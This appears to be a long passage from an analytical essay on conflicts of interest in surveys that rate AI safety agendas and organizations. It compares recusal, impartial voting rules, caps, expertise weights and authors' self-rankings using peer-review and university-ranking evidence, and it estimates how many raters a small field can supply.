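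The two sides mainly disagreed about how much of an expert's knowledge is lost when the expert can only answer questions. Habryka relied on his own experience on committees, and nobody in the discussion had counted how often recusal had prevented a good grant. Complaints from recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund support his point that time is short, but his alternative also takes time because somebody has to collect the extra references.

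His argument carries less weight for a survey than for a small committee. When 40 people rate a well-known agenda, excluding one insider removes one rating, and no project depends on that person to argue for it. The argument carries more weight for an obscure agenda that only its own staff understand. The staff could preserve some of their knowledge by writing a short factual note for other respondents to read before rating. They could also use the note to promote their work, so the organizer should ask for specific facts, such as which results an independent team has reproduced.

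Several commenters wanted a neutral person to decide difficult cases. One described the Australian Public Service, where staff report any real or perceived conflict to a senior manager, who decides how to handle it and keeps a private record. A survey could give this job to the outside statistician who holds the list of ties. The statistician, rather than each respondent, would decide which ties count, and respondents could explain a blank answer without publishing a past relationship.

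Habryka conceded that the fund would not disclose members' ties when it rejected an application, because it did not publish its rejections. If a member helped to reject a competitor of their own organization, no public record would show it.

### Two surveys that ban own votes

Academic reputation surveys handle own ratings more simply, by not allowing them. The Philosophical Gourmet Report ranks graduate programs by asking philosophers to score departments from 0 to 5. In its 2021–22 edition, evaluators could not score their own department or the one that awarded their highest degree. QS, which publishes world university rankings, asks academics to name the universities they consider best in their field, but does not let them name their own.

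The philosophers' rule accounts for loyalty that can outlast a job. A comparable rule in AI safety would stop respondents from rating an organization that trained them, even if they left years ago. Neither rule covers loyalty to a school of thought, so a philosopher can still favor departments full of people who share their approach, just as an interpretability researcher can favor another interpretability team.

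The harm a hostile respondent can do also depends on the question format. A QS respondent can leave a rival university off the list but can't give it a low score, so the rival loses at most one nomination. On a scale from 1 to 10, a hostile respondent can do more harm by giving a very low score. The QS survey is also so large that one university's staff cast a tiny share of the votes, whereas in a survey of 50 AI safety researchers, ten may work on the same agenda.

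### What happened when panel members stepped back

The best-known evidence that recusal can fail comes from *Nepotism and Sexism in Peer-Review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997), which studied 114 applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council. Committee members could not score applicants they were affiliated with, but these applicants still received competence scores about 0.22 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than equally productive applicants without such a tie. On a scale from 1 to 10, the equivalent gap would be about half a point.

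Wennerås and Wold concluded that the neutral reviewers had made up for their colleague's absence by raising their own scores. The reviewers may have wanted to please someone they would meet again, or assumed that a colleague's protégé must be good. A less troubling possibility is that the protégés were better than their publication records showed, since strong laboratories produce both committee members and good applicants.

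*Persistent Nepotism in Peer-Review* (Sandström and Hällsten, 2008) examined a later round of applications for Swedish medical research funding, using publication measures that allowed for differences between fields. Applicants with a tie to a reviewer still had a bonus of about 15% on their scores. The original study had also found that women needed to be far more productive than men to get the same score, but in the newer data women had an advantage of about 10%. Because the bonus for ties appeared in both studies, it is harder to dismiss as an accident of one year's applications, though differences in quality that neither study measured could explain it.

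Survey respondents don't meet with the person who has recused herself, and they usually don't know who she is, so they have less reason to be polite. But they may know that a friend founded the organization they are rating, and excluding the founder's own rating doesn't remove any bias in her friends' ratings.

American drug panels show how little excluding conflicted voters can change. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict, yet only about 1% of members recused themselves. When the researchers recalculated votes on particular drugs without the conflicted voters, the margin was less favorable to the drug at most meetings, but the majority did not change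 at any of them.

That result is more reassuring about yes-or-no decisions than about surveys. If a panel approves a drug by 12 votes to 3 and three of the supporters have conflicts, the vote without them is still 9 to 3. But when two agendas are close in a ranking, excluding a few ratings can change their order. The recalculation also removed only the conflicted members' votes, so it would understate their influence if they had persuaded their colleagues before the vote. Survey respondents answer separately, so excluding an own rating removes more of that person's influence than it would on a panel.

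### What exclusion misses

Excluding self-ratings works well when raters only overrate their own work, but it doesn't stop them from underrating competitors. It can also make honest differences in how strictly people rate look like differences in merit.

Suppose a survey covers three agendas, A, B and C, that all deserve a 6. Ten respondents work on A, three on B and three on C, and everyone rates all three agendas. The table shows the average scores under different kinds of behavior. Everyone rates honestly except where stated.

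| How people rate | A, own ratings included | B and C, own ratings included | A, own ratings excluded | B and C, own ratings excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone adds a point to their own agenda | 6.63 | 6.19 | 6 | 6 |
| Only A's staff mark their rivals down to 5 | 6 | 5.38 | 6 | 5.23 |
| A's staff are strict and give everything a 5 | 5.38 | 5.38 | 6 | 5.23 |

When everyone inflates their own agenda, A gains most because it has the most staff, and excluding own ratings removes the bias completely. When A's staff mark their rivals down, exclusion makes the bias slightly worse. B's score then comes from ten ratings of 5 by A's staff and three ratings of 6 by C's staff, which average 68/13, or 5.23, and C's score is the same. A's score stays at 6 because it comes only from the six honest raters who work on B and C.

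The strict staff are a less obvious danger. If the organizer includes all ratings, their strictness lowers every agenda's score equally and doesn't change the order. Once the organizer excludes own ratings, it lowers the score of every agenda except their own, A. A large group of demanding researchers can therefore push its own agenda to the top even if everyone rates in good faith.

The rating model adjusts for each rater's generosity, which makes the three agendas' scores equal again in both cases where A's staff give B and C a 5. The adjustment fails if A's staff mark down only their closest rival. If they give B a 5 and C a 6, B scores 0.87 points below C in the model, compared with 0.77 in the plain averages.

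Own ratings also help the organizer tell whether A's staff are strict with everyone or are marking rivals down. Strict staff would give A a 5 as well, while staff who were marking rivals down would give it a 6. A 6 isn't proof of strategy, because staff who sincerely think A is better would also give it a 6, but without own ratings the organizer can't see whether staff rate A above its rivals. An organizer should therefore collect own ratings even when the published averages leave them out.

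A full point is probably larger than the typical penalty. Liu and Shen found that judges penalized a compatriot's close rivals only about 7% as much as they favored the compatriot, though this is probably an underestimate. If AI safety respondents who overrate their own agenda by a point behaved the same way, they would take 0.07 points off a rival, and B would lose about 0.05 points in the example. A ban on own ratings may also lead strategic respondents to mark down competitors more, because they would have no other way to help their own side.

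AI safety funders already ask organizations to judge proposals in their own area. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes a group of nine organizations that reviewed 30 to 35 proposed grants, giving each a positive or negative opinion or abstaining. The company that administers the fund's grants uses these opinions when deciding whether a grant is too risky to facilitate. It especially values input from organizations working in the same area as the proposal. These organizations are well placed to spot a harmful project, but they may also compete with it for staff and donations.

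The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, three of the four panel members that agreed to be named, were recommended for money from the fund in 2025. Members can abstain, but the page describing the panel does not require them to do so when a proposal competes with their own work. Their individual answers go only to the company's staff and to funders. This lets members criticize a project frankly, but it also prevents applicants from checking whether a rival was among the critics. The opinions are not binding, which limits the harm.

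The fund's method of allocating money offers more protection. A recommender who gives a rival a low curve withholds only their own share, and anyone else who likes the rival can still fund it. When ratings are averaged, by contrast, every low rating counts against an item, however much others like it.

### Rules under which a ballot can't help its own side

An impartial mechanism is a voting rule under which no one's ballot can change whether their own side wins. It deals with both overrating one's own side and underrating rivals, because neither affects the respondent's own chances.

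Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, studied a group that must give a prize to one of its members. Each member nominates someone else and cares only about winning. Under plurality voting, a member in a close race can win by nominating a hopeless candidate instead of the main competitor. Holzman and Moulin found impartial rules, which prevent this, but they also proved that no impartial rule can guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that a person whom everyone else nominates will win.

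A contest between two organizations, A and B, shows why such problems arise. Each may endorse the other, and one of them must win. If both endorse, any fixed rule has to pick one, say A. If B then withdraws its endorsement, A has no votes and B has one, so a sensible rule picks B. B has then turned a loss into a win by changing its own ballot. The only ways to prevent this are to ignore the votes in some cases or to pick the winner partly by chance.

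*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2011) describes randomized methods for choosing several winners from a group whose members vote on one another. The simplest method divides the group in two at random. In an AI safety survey, an organizer might randomly split eight organizations into two groups of four and announce in advance that two from each group will win. Staff in each group would rate only the organizations in the other group.

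Someone who works at an organization in the first group helps decide which two organizations win in the second group, but her ratings can't change the number of winners in her own group. Her employer competes only with the three other organizations in its group, and she doesn't rate any of them. She gains nothing by exaggerating, so she may as well give her honest opinion.

The number of winners from each group must be fixed. If the organizer instead gave the four places to the highest scores overall, a rater could help her employer by giving everyone in the second group a low rating.

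The drawback is that good organizations sometimes lose because they landed in a strong group. With eight organizations, four places and perfectly accurate ratings, the best four split evenly between the groups only 51% of the time. In 46% of random splits, three of them are in the same group and one loses. In the remaining 3%, all four are in the same group and two lose. On average, about 3.5 of the best four win. With 30 organizations and ten places, an average of nine of the best ten win.

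These losses are milder than they look, because the organization that misses out is the weakest of the good ones in its group, and its replacement is often nearly as good. An organizer could reduce the losses further by pairing organizations with similar results in an earlier survey and splitting each pair between the groups. Alon and colleagues prove a much weaker guarantee for the two-group version, since it has to cover the worst case. On average, the winners receive at least a quarter of the votes that the best possible set of winners would receive. With many winners and more groups, the guarantee approaches all of those votes.

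Accuracy also suffers because only half the respondents rate each organization, which increases the random error in its average by about 40%. Some of the lost ratings would have come from the most knowledgeable respondents. Two interpretability teams can still rate each other if they are in different groups. But when the items are whole agendas, everyone who works on interpretability is in the same group as that agenda and can't rate it, so the ratings lose the insight that Li found in close reviewers.

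Ties to items in both groups are a more serious obstacle in AI safety. If each respondent has ties to three of 30 items and the organizer splits the items at random into two groups of 15, only 22% of respondents will have all three ties in the same group. Everyone else could use their ballot to help an item they have a tie to, and skipping that item wouldn't prevent this because they could still mark down its competitors. Putting closely connected items in the same group would help. But when one funder supports much of the field, an organizer may find no division that leaves enough eligible raters.

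Impartiality also doesn't correct sincere errors. A researcher who has convinced herself that only one style of work is rigorous will favor that style in the other group too. And impartiality doesn't stop two organizations in different groups from agreeing to support each other.

The rule works better for a funder with a fixed number of grants than for a survey that publishes a single ranking. Once donors can compare scores across the groups, respondents again have a reason to mark the other group down. To remove that reason, the organizer would have to publish two separate rankings, and donors would have to decide how much money each group gets before seeing either.

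## Weights, caps and corrections that keep own ratings in

Leaving out own ratings also leaves out what insiders know. An organizer who wants to keep some of that knowledge can include own ratings but adjust their influence. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 10, an organization's five staff all rate it 9 and 15 outsiders all rate it 6. The organization's score then depends heavily on how the organizer combines the ratings.

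| Treatment | Calculation | Score | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (5 × 9 + 15 × 6) / 20 | 6.75 | Staff and outsiders are equally reliable |
| Own ratings left out | 15 × 6 / 15 | 6.00 | Staff add nothing useful |
| Staff count as one voice | (9 + 15 × 6) / 16 | 6.19 | Five colleagues know no more than one |
| Staff capped at 10% of the weight | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 6 | 6.30 | Staff deserve some influence, up to a fixed limit |
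| Staff get double expertise weight | (10 × 9 + 15 × 6) / 25 | 7.20 | Staff's knowledge outweighs their bias |
| Estimated gap of 2 subtracted from staff ratings | (5 × 7 + 15 × 6) / 20 | 6.25 | The whole gap is bias, and all staff share it equally |
| Median | Middle of the 20 ratings | 6.00 | Most raters have no tie and roughly agree |

The median is right if the organization deserves a 6, but if it deserves a 9, even the double weight leaves its score 1.8 points too low.

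### One voice per organization

Counting colleagues as one voice stops a large employer from outvoting a small one. This makes sense if colleagues mostly repeat one another, but they rarely agree that completely. A standard formula estimates how many independent opinions a group of *n* people is worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five staff are worth about 1.7 independent raters, so a single voice gives them too little weight.

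The rule can also have no effect when the organizer applies it to everyone. If the 15 outsiders come from three organizations with five respondents each, they count as three voices, and the score is (9 + 6 + 6 + 6) / 4 = 6.75, the same as the plain mean.

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed 25 attendees at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders of effective altruism's community-building organizations. One question asked how large a one-year grant each organization could use before extra spending became less than half as cost-effective as it was then. Rethink Priorities averaged the answers of colleagues at the same organization and left out one very high answer from a respondent who would have passed the money on to similar organizations. The remaining figures averaged $7.8 million and totaled $86.25 million, which implies 11 organizations.

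The survey was estimating a total, so it had to average answers from colleagues at the same organization. Otherwise, two colleagues who each reported that their employer needed $5 million would have added $10 million to the total. Averaging didn't correct for exaggeration, because everyone assessed their own organization and there were no outside estimates to compare with a leader's inflated one.

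Counting each organization once also doesn't correct for interests shared across organizations. Fundraisers from five organizations, for example, would still be counted five times on the value of fundraising. The median attendee judged outreach to very wealthy people to be 7.5 times as valuable as outreach at top universities. Rethink Priorities warned that the event's focus may have influenced this answer, since some attendees were there because they worked in communications and fundraising.

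### Caps on own votes

Times Higher Education lets academics vote for their own university in the survey for its university rankings, but limits how much those votes count. The survey asks academics to name up to 15 universities that are best for teaching in their field and up to 15 that are best for research. The answers determine about a third of a university's overall score.

Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2026 methodology* (2025) describes a cap, introduced in 2023, that limits votes from a university's own academics to 10% of its total. If a university gets 90 votes from elsewhere and 60 from its own academics, those 60 count as 10. Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2027* (2026), a web summary of the latest edition's methods, doesn't restate the cap.

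Times Higher Education chose not to ban academics' votes for their own university. Caddow, a data scientist at the company, argues in *A vote for diversity* (2024) that academics who think their university is one of the world's best should be free to say so. Caddow sees a problem only when a university abuses the system, for example by telling its staff how to vote. The cap had affected only a handful of universities. Ross, who was chief data officer when the company introduced the cap, writes in *Unwinding reputation in the rankings* (2026) that academics in experiments seem fairly realistic about their own university, though QS, the rival ranking, bans own votes anyway. The article gives no details of the experiments.

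For the organization with five staff and 15 outsiders, a 10% cap reduces each staff rating to a third of a vote. The cap also limits the effect of exaggeration. If all five staff raised their ratings from 9 to 10, the capped score would rise from 6.3 to 6.4, while the plain mean would rise from 6.75 to 7.

The 10% cap rarely affects a university because most of its votes come from elsewhere. In an AI safety survey, it would affect many items, since two raters with ties to an item are already 10% of a panel of 20. If half of the 20 had ties, each of those ten would keep only a ninth of a vote. If all 20 had ties, no weighting could satisfy the cap.

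A limit on votes for one's own university doesn't stop two universities from agreeing to vote for each other. Times Higher Education therefore divides each university's votes by the number of institutions they come from. A hundred votes from five institutions give a ratio of 20, compared with two if they came from 50. The company can set a maximum ratio and reduce the weight of votes that exceed it. An organizer who copied this rule in a small field could mistake specialization for collusion. If only three organizations understand an agenda, most of its informed ratings will come from those three, even if they haven't coordinated their votes.

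### Expertise weights

An expertise weight gives more influence to people who supposedly know more. If the organizer doubles the weight of the five staff because they know the organization best, their share of the total weight rises from 25% to 40%. The error they add to the average equals their bias multiplied by their share of the weight. If the staff rate the organization two points too high, they raise the plain mean by 0.5 points and the weighted mean by 0.8.

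Weighting ratings by expertise tends to increase the bias because people who have published on an agenda, worked on it for years or say they know it well often have careers that depend on it. In the 2020 survey in which OpenAI's own employees raised its weighted score, Open Phil tended to give higher weights to people who had been in the field longer. Those people had also had more time to form ties to employers, co-authors and friends.

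Doubling the staff's weight can still make the average more accurate if the organization deserves more than about 7, that is, if at least a third of the three-point difference between staff and outsiders comes from the staff's better knowledge.

The organizer can avoid most of the danger by applying expertise weights only to items that a respondent has no tie to. An interpretability researcher's rating might count double for another technical agenda but only once for her own. The credential used to set the weights also matters, since the Novo Nordisk Foundation's reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* were no better than the others at predicting success.

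### Subtracting the gap, or taking the median

An organizer who has estimated the average own-rating gap can subtract it from every own rating. With a gap of two points, the staff's 9s become 7s. Those are still a point above the outsiders' ratings because the gap at this organization is larger than average. The staff may know something good about their employer that outsiders don't, or they may be more biased than most.

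Subtracting the whole gap assumes the outsiders are right and discards the staff's better knowledge along with their bias. If half of the two-point gap comes from knowledge, the organizer should subtract one point, which gives a score of 6.5. Evidence from other fields suggested that bias makes up a quarter to three quarters of a gap this size. Subtracting those amounts gives scores between 6.38 and 6.63, and publishing that range is safer than a single corrected score.

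A uniform correction also lowers the ratings of staff who didn't inflate them. If the five staff had agreed with the outsiders and given their organization a 6, subtracting two points from their ratings would have produced a score of 5.5, lower than any rating it received. Staff who know about the correction in advance can cancel it by adding two points to their ratings, unless that would exceed the top of the scale.

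An advantage of the median is that it doesn't depend on how far the staff exaggerate. It would stay at 6 even if all five gave their organization a 10, but only because the outsiders all agree. If 15 outsiders are instead split evenly among ratings of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, their mean and median are still 6, but adding the staff's five 9s raises the median to 7 and the mean only to 6.75. If staff outnumber outsiders and all give a 9, the median is 9. Medians of whole-number ratings also produce many ties, so they are a poor basis for ranking 30 agendas.

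### Asking staff to rank only their own projects

Staff may know which of their projects is strongest even if they overrate all of them. An organizer can therefore ask staff only to rank their own projects, and have outsiders score them. A bias that raises staff's ratings of all their projects equally doesn't change the order.

Su (2021), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, developed a formal version of this idea, called the isotonic mechanism, for conferences where authors submit several papers. Applied to an organization's projects, it has three steps:

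1. Outsiders score each project.
2. The owner ranks the projects from best to worst, without scoring them.
3. The organizer finds the adjusted scores that are closest to the outsiders' scores but agree with the owner's ranking.

The last step finds the adjusted scores *r* that minimize the sum of (*y* − *r*)² over all projects, where *y* stands for the outsiders' scores and no project can have a higher *r* than one ranked above it. The organizer can do this by hand. They list the outsiders' scores in the owner's order, find a project that scores higher than the one above it, and give both the average of the two. They repeat this, treating projects that already share an average as a group, until no project scores higher than the one above it.

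Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, give an example with four papers that reviewers scored 8, 7, 4 and 3. The author agrees with this order except that they rank the third paper above the second, which puts the scores in the order 8, 4, 7 and 3. Because the 4 now comes before the 7, both papers get their average, 5.5.

The four scores add up to 22 before and after the adjustment. The method always preserves the total, so staff can't change the average that outsiders' scores give their organization, whatever order they put its projects in. The drawback is that the method ignores anything staff know about how their organization compares with others.

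### When honesty pays

Su proves that an honest ranking gives the owner the best expected result under three conditions:

- The owner's total benefit is the sum of the benefits from each project, and each extra point on a project is worth at least as much as the point before it. Economists call such a benefit convex.
- The owner knows the true order of the projects.
- The outsiders' errors are as likely to fall on one project as on another.

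Su also shows that owners don't need to know the full order. They still do best by being honest if they only sort projects into better and worse groups, or choose the more accurate of two imperfect rankings.

The condition on benefits matters most for funding. Suppose outsiders correctly score an owner's two projects 8 and 4. The scores stay the same if the owner ranks the projects honestly, but both become 6 if the owner reverses the ranking. If high scores bring disproportionate rewards, such as a prize for an 8, the owner does better by being honest. But if a funder supports every project that scores at least 6, lying gets the owner two grants instead of one.

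*Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) gives a similar example in which an author gets three papers accepted by ranking the best one last. Many grant decisions involve a cutoff, so an AI safety funder couldn't rely on Su's guarantee. Picking a single winner is safer, since *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows that honesty is an author's best strategy under a weaker condition when choosing one best paper.

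Su points out two other ways to manipulate the result. An owner can submit weak projects and rank them last. If outsiders score one of them too highly, the method averages that score with the scores of the better projects ranked above it, which raises theirs. When a project has several owners, one of them can rank it last to help their other projects. Two AI safety organizations that share a project could have the same incentive.

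*Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses further worries that commenters raised about the experiment. Senior researchers might favor papers by students who are about to enter the job market, and authors might learn over several years how to exploit the method. In an AI safety organization, a research lead might protect a junior colleague's project, and everyone might put their own project first. The organizer can reduce the bias toward people's own projects by asking several staff for rankings and having each leave out the projects they work on.

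### What authors' rankings predicted at ICML

ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has collected authors' rankings of their own papers since 2023. In the first year, 1,342 authors ranked a total of 2,592 submissions just after the deadline, before any reviews came in.

The rankings predicted review scores only weakly. Su and colleagues found that authors' highest-ranked papers averaged 4.80 on a scale from 1 to 10, and their lowest-ranked papers averaged 4.50. For 42% of authors, the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as well as the highest-ranked one. Even so, ICML accepted about 38% of the highest-ranked papers and 26% of the lowest-ranked ones.

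To test the isotonic mechanism, the researchers picked one review score at random for each paper and adjusted it using the authors' rankings of their own papers. They then compared the original and adjusted scores with the average of the paper's other reviews. The adjusted scores had 19% to 23% less squared error, depending on how the researchers combined co-authors' rankings.

Part of this improvement doesn't come from authors' knowledge. If two papers both deserve a 5 but get a 3 and a 7, a random ranking has a 50% chance of turning both scores into 5. The gain would also be smaller in a survey where 15 outsiders rate each project, because an average of 15 ratings contains much less noise than a single review.

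Authors' rankings predicted citations better. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, followed 1,527 of the papers for 16 months. The highest-ranked papers averaged 20 citations, twice as many as the lowest-ranked. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had at least one author who ranked them first, and five had at least one who ranked them last.

The researchers also compared the authors' rankings with the reviewers' scores for accepted papers. They sorted each author's papers once by each measure.

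| Accepted papers sorted by | Mean citations, top and bottom paper | 75th percentile, top and bottom paper |
|---|---|---|
| Author's own ranking | 27.4 and 13.8 | 21 and 15 |
| Final review score | 25.6 and 17.6 | 21 and 15 |

The authors' rankings separated the means more clearly, but at the 75th percentile the two measures did equally well. So authors seem to have been better than reviewers mainly at spotting their rare big successes, which may be what a funder most wants to know. Authors can make their favorite papers more successful by promoting them. The results held after the researchers allowed for self-citations and for when authors posted preprints, but the effects of talks and follow-up work are harder to remove.

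None of this shows that authors can judge how their work compares with other people's. Su and colleagues cite two earlier surveys in which authors overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance. Authors can be too optimistic about all their own papers and still rank those papers usefully.

The 2023 authors also knew that their rankings wouldn't affect any decision, and only 59% said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it did. ICML first used the rankings in its reviewing process in 2026, under a policy that Su and Su describe in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*. The conference calculates how far the isotonic mechanism would move each paper's score and tells the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, which papers would move most. The chairs don't learn whether the authors' rankings would raise or lower the score, but they can then recruit another reviewer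 or check the existing reviews.

For papers with several authors, ICML adjusts the scores separately for each author and averages the results. This reduced error most in the 2023 data. Unlike two alternatives the researchers tested, though, it doesn't generally guarantee that honesty is an author's best strategy. In May 2026, Su and colleagues said a randomized experiment was under way at that year's conference and that they expected to report findings later in the year.

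An AI safety survey could use staff rankings just as cautiously. If an organization's staff rank a project first and outsiders score it lowest, the survey organizer can ask the staff for specific evidence and show it to the outsiders before they rate again. This wouldn't help an organization with only one project. It also wouldn't make scores comparable between agendas whose raters differ in strictness. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) identifies this limit for conferences.

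### Publishing the ranking under several treatments

A single published ranking doesn't show how much the order depends on the treatment of own ratings. Call the organization with five staff and 15 outsiders A. Suppose 20 people also rate each of two other organizations, B and C. B gets an 8 from two staff, a 7 from nine outsiders and a 6 from another nine. C gets a 9 from one staff member and an 8 from 19 outsiders.

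| Treatment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 6.75 | 6.65 | 8.05 |
| Own ratings left out | 6.00 | 6.50 | 8.00 |
| Staff count as one voice | 6.19 | 6.58 | 8.05 |
| Staff capped at 10% | 6.30 | 6.65 | 8.05 |
| Staff get double weight | 7.20 | 6.77 | 8.10 |
| Gap of 2 subtracted | 6.25 | 6.45 | 7.95 |
| Median | 6.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 |

C ranks first under all seven treatments, so a donor needn't worry about how the organizer handled own ratings. A ranks above B in the plain mean and with double weights, but below B under the other five treatments. The organizer should publish the order under each treatment and mark A and B as "second or third, depending on how own ratings count."

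For items with fewer than five raters who have ties to them, such as B and C, the organizer should publish only the ranks, because readers could work out individual ratings by comparing the scores.

The organizer should also choose the main treatment of own ratings before seeing any ratings, and say so. Expertise weights and a cap can both be justified, so someone who saw the ratings first could choose whichever favored the agenda or organization they preferred.

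Open Phil reran its 2020 analysis without the 30% of respondents who had the lowest weights, to see whether people it knew little about had affected the results. The main results hardly changed, but those people had counted for little in the weighted results anyway. Open Phil would have had to leave out each organization's own staff to find out how far OpenAI's place depended on its own employees.

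Average ratings are also subject to random error. If ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of 20 ratings has a standard error of about a third of a point. Donors could then learn very little from A's 0.1-point lead over B in the plain mean, even if no rater had a tie to either. In its 2027 edition, Times Higher Education gives exact places only to the top 300 universities and puts the rest in bands, because the differences between their scores aren't statistically significant. An AI safety survey could likewise put C first and list A and B together below it.

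## Whether a small field can do without own ratings

Capping, weighting or correcting researchers' ratings of their own agendas and organizations requires a guess about how biased those ratings are. Leaving them out requires no such guess, but it works only if enough other people can rate the same agenda or organization. AI safety has perhaps 1,500 full-time staff and dozens of agendas, so many items may have too few other raters.

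### How many people can judge one agenda

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 500 full-time-equivalent staff at 49 organizations working on AI policy, governance and advocacy, and about 620 at 68 organizations working on technical AI safety. Staff numbers were growing by roughly 30% a year in the first group and about 21% in the second. If both rates have held since September 2025, the total at the end of 2026 is close to 1,500. Such counts miss many university researchers because they cover only organizations that focus on AI safety. They can also be wrong about the organizations they cover. This one gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI ten technical staff, while a researcher there estimated 18.

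MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, paid for a map of the whole field in spring 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who gathered the data and expects MATS to publish the results later in the year, reports that headcounts are hard to get right because some people hold posts at several organizations. One person appeared in senior positions at four. Several others held more than one post, often because they had funded the organizations and then become leaders or advisers there. Adding up staff pages counts these people several times. They are also awkward respondents for a survey, because they know a lot about the field and have ties to much of it.

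Far fewer people work on any single agenda. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives estimates for each agenda, based on about two hours' work per entry. They range from three people for the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, to between 100 and 200 for reverse-engineering neural networks. At least 16 agendas have ten people or fewer. The estimates are very rough. The one for AI control, which designs safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them, is 5 to 50 people.

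People can judge an agenda without working on it. About one in ten of the people O'Brien and colleagues invited to their survey responded. At that rate, an agenda with 30 full-time researchers and another 30 people who know it well from neighboring work would get six raters, about three of whom would work on it. An agenda with five researchers and 15 knowledgeable outsiders would get only two raters.

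### How many items would keep enough raters

The rater counts in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues were close to that estimate, with a median of six people rating an area's importance. Of the 76 ranked areas, 34 had only three or four raters for importance, tractability or both, including eight of the top 15. Another 29 areas were left out of the ranking because two or fewer people had rated their importance or their tractability, even though the team sent 45 extra invitations to experts in categories with few responses.

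The survey ranked an area only if at least three people rated it on each question. Nine of the ranked areas had exactly three raters on one or both questions, so excluding a single person could have removed any of them from the ranking.

To see how much a ban on own ratings would cost, assume that each rater has the same chance *t* of having a tie to the item, independently of the others. The probability that at least three of six raters have no tie is

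Σ C(6, *k*)(1 − *t*)^*k* *t*^(6 − *k*), summed over *k* = 3, 4, 5 and 6,

where C(6, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from six. If half of raters have ties, the answer is 42/64, or 66%. If 70% have ties, it falls to 26%.

| | 30% have ties | 50% have ties | 70% have ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping three raters out of 4 | 65% | 31% | 8% |
| Chance of keeping three raters out of 6 | 93% | 66% | 26% |
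| Chance of keeping three raters out of 10 | Over 99% | 95% | 62% |
| Expected number of the 76 ranked areas that would remain | 60 | 43 | 22 |

The bottom row shows the same calculation for every ranked area, using the smaller of each area's two rater counts. If half of the raters had ties, the ranking would lose about 33 areas, including about seven of its top 15.

Ties are unlikely to be spread this evenly. If 20% of raters had ties in half of the six-rater areas and 80% had ties in the other half, an area's average chance of keeping three raters would be 54% instead of 66%. Nearly all the losses would come from the second group, where only one area in ten would keep that many. A ban therefore mostly removes agendas that few outsiders understand. Many of these are new, and a funder looking for neglected work may most want to hear about them.

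Recruiting more raters would solve the problem, but many are needed. For a 90% chance of keeping at least three untied raters, an item needs nine raters if half of raters have ties and 16 if 70% do. Only one area in the survey had 16 raters on both questions. Getting 16 for all 105 areas would take 1,680 assessments, about three times the 546 that O'Brien and colleagues collected. At the same response rate, the team would have had to invite nearly 1,600 people, more than twice the technical staff in the 2025 count.

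A shorter list is much easier to cover. With 16 raters each, 30 broad agendas would need 480 assessments, fewer than the survey obtained. An organizer who wants to exclude own ratings should therefore ask about fewer, broader items, although these are less useful to a funder choosing between specific projects.

### What counts as a tie

Excluding an organization's employees from rating it removes few raters. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had about 31 of the 620 technical staff in the 2025 count, or 5%. Its staff would be more likely than most people to have an opinion of METR. But even if each of six raters had a 25% chance of working there, at least three would be non-employees 96% of the time.

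For an agenda, the equivalent rule excludes everyone who works on it, which may be half of the people who understand it. Excluding their recent co-authors removes more, and excluding everyone who shares a major funder with the agenda could remove most of the rest, because so much of the field's money comes from one source.

In 2024, more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which Coefficient Giving advises. Manifund, a platform that connects donors with projects, lists Coefficient Giving at $409 million for 2025 in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), about 72% of the $566 million from all the funders in its table. For 2026, Manifund expects $1 billion from Coefficient Giving out of about $1.85 billion, or 54%.

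The 2026 share is probably too high because the $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks. If $700 million of it went to AI safety, the share would be 45%. Both years' totals also count some money twice, because some funders give through others. The share is expected to fall because other funders are growing, not because Coefficient Giving is pulling back. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation's giving to rise from nothing to $250 million, and Longview Philanthropy's from $60 million to $200 million.

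Moskovitz's money also reaches organizations by other routes, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, where he is providing $29 million of the $63 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the amount the organization directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025. A respondent who worries about the next grant has more reason to please the staff who choose grants than the donor who funds them, so the survey should record a tie to Coefficient Giving even when the money isn't Moskovitz's.

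Arb Research's review lists Coefficient Giving, under its current or former name, as a funder of at least 18 technical agendas. Coefficient Giving also funded the review. If respondents' salaries came from philanthropic funders in proportion to 2025 spending, about 70% of respondents would share a main funder with any agenda that relied on Coefficient Giving. If those respondents were excluded, such an agenda with six raters would have only a 26% chance of keeping at least three. The true proportion is lower because companies and universities pay many researchers, but company staff often have ties of their own.

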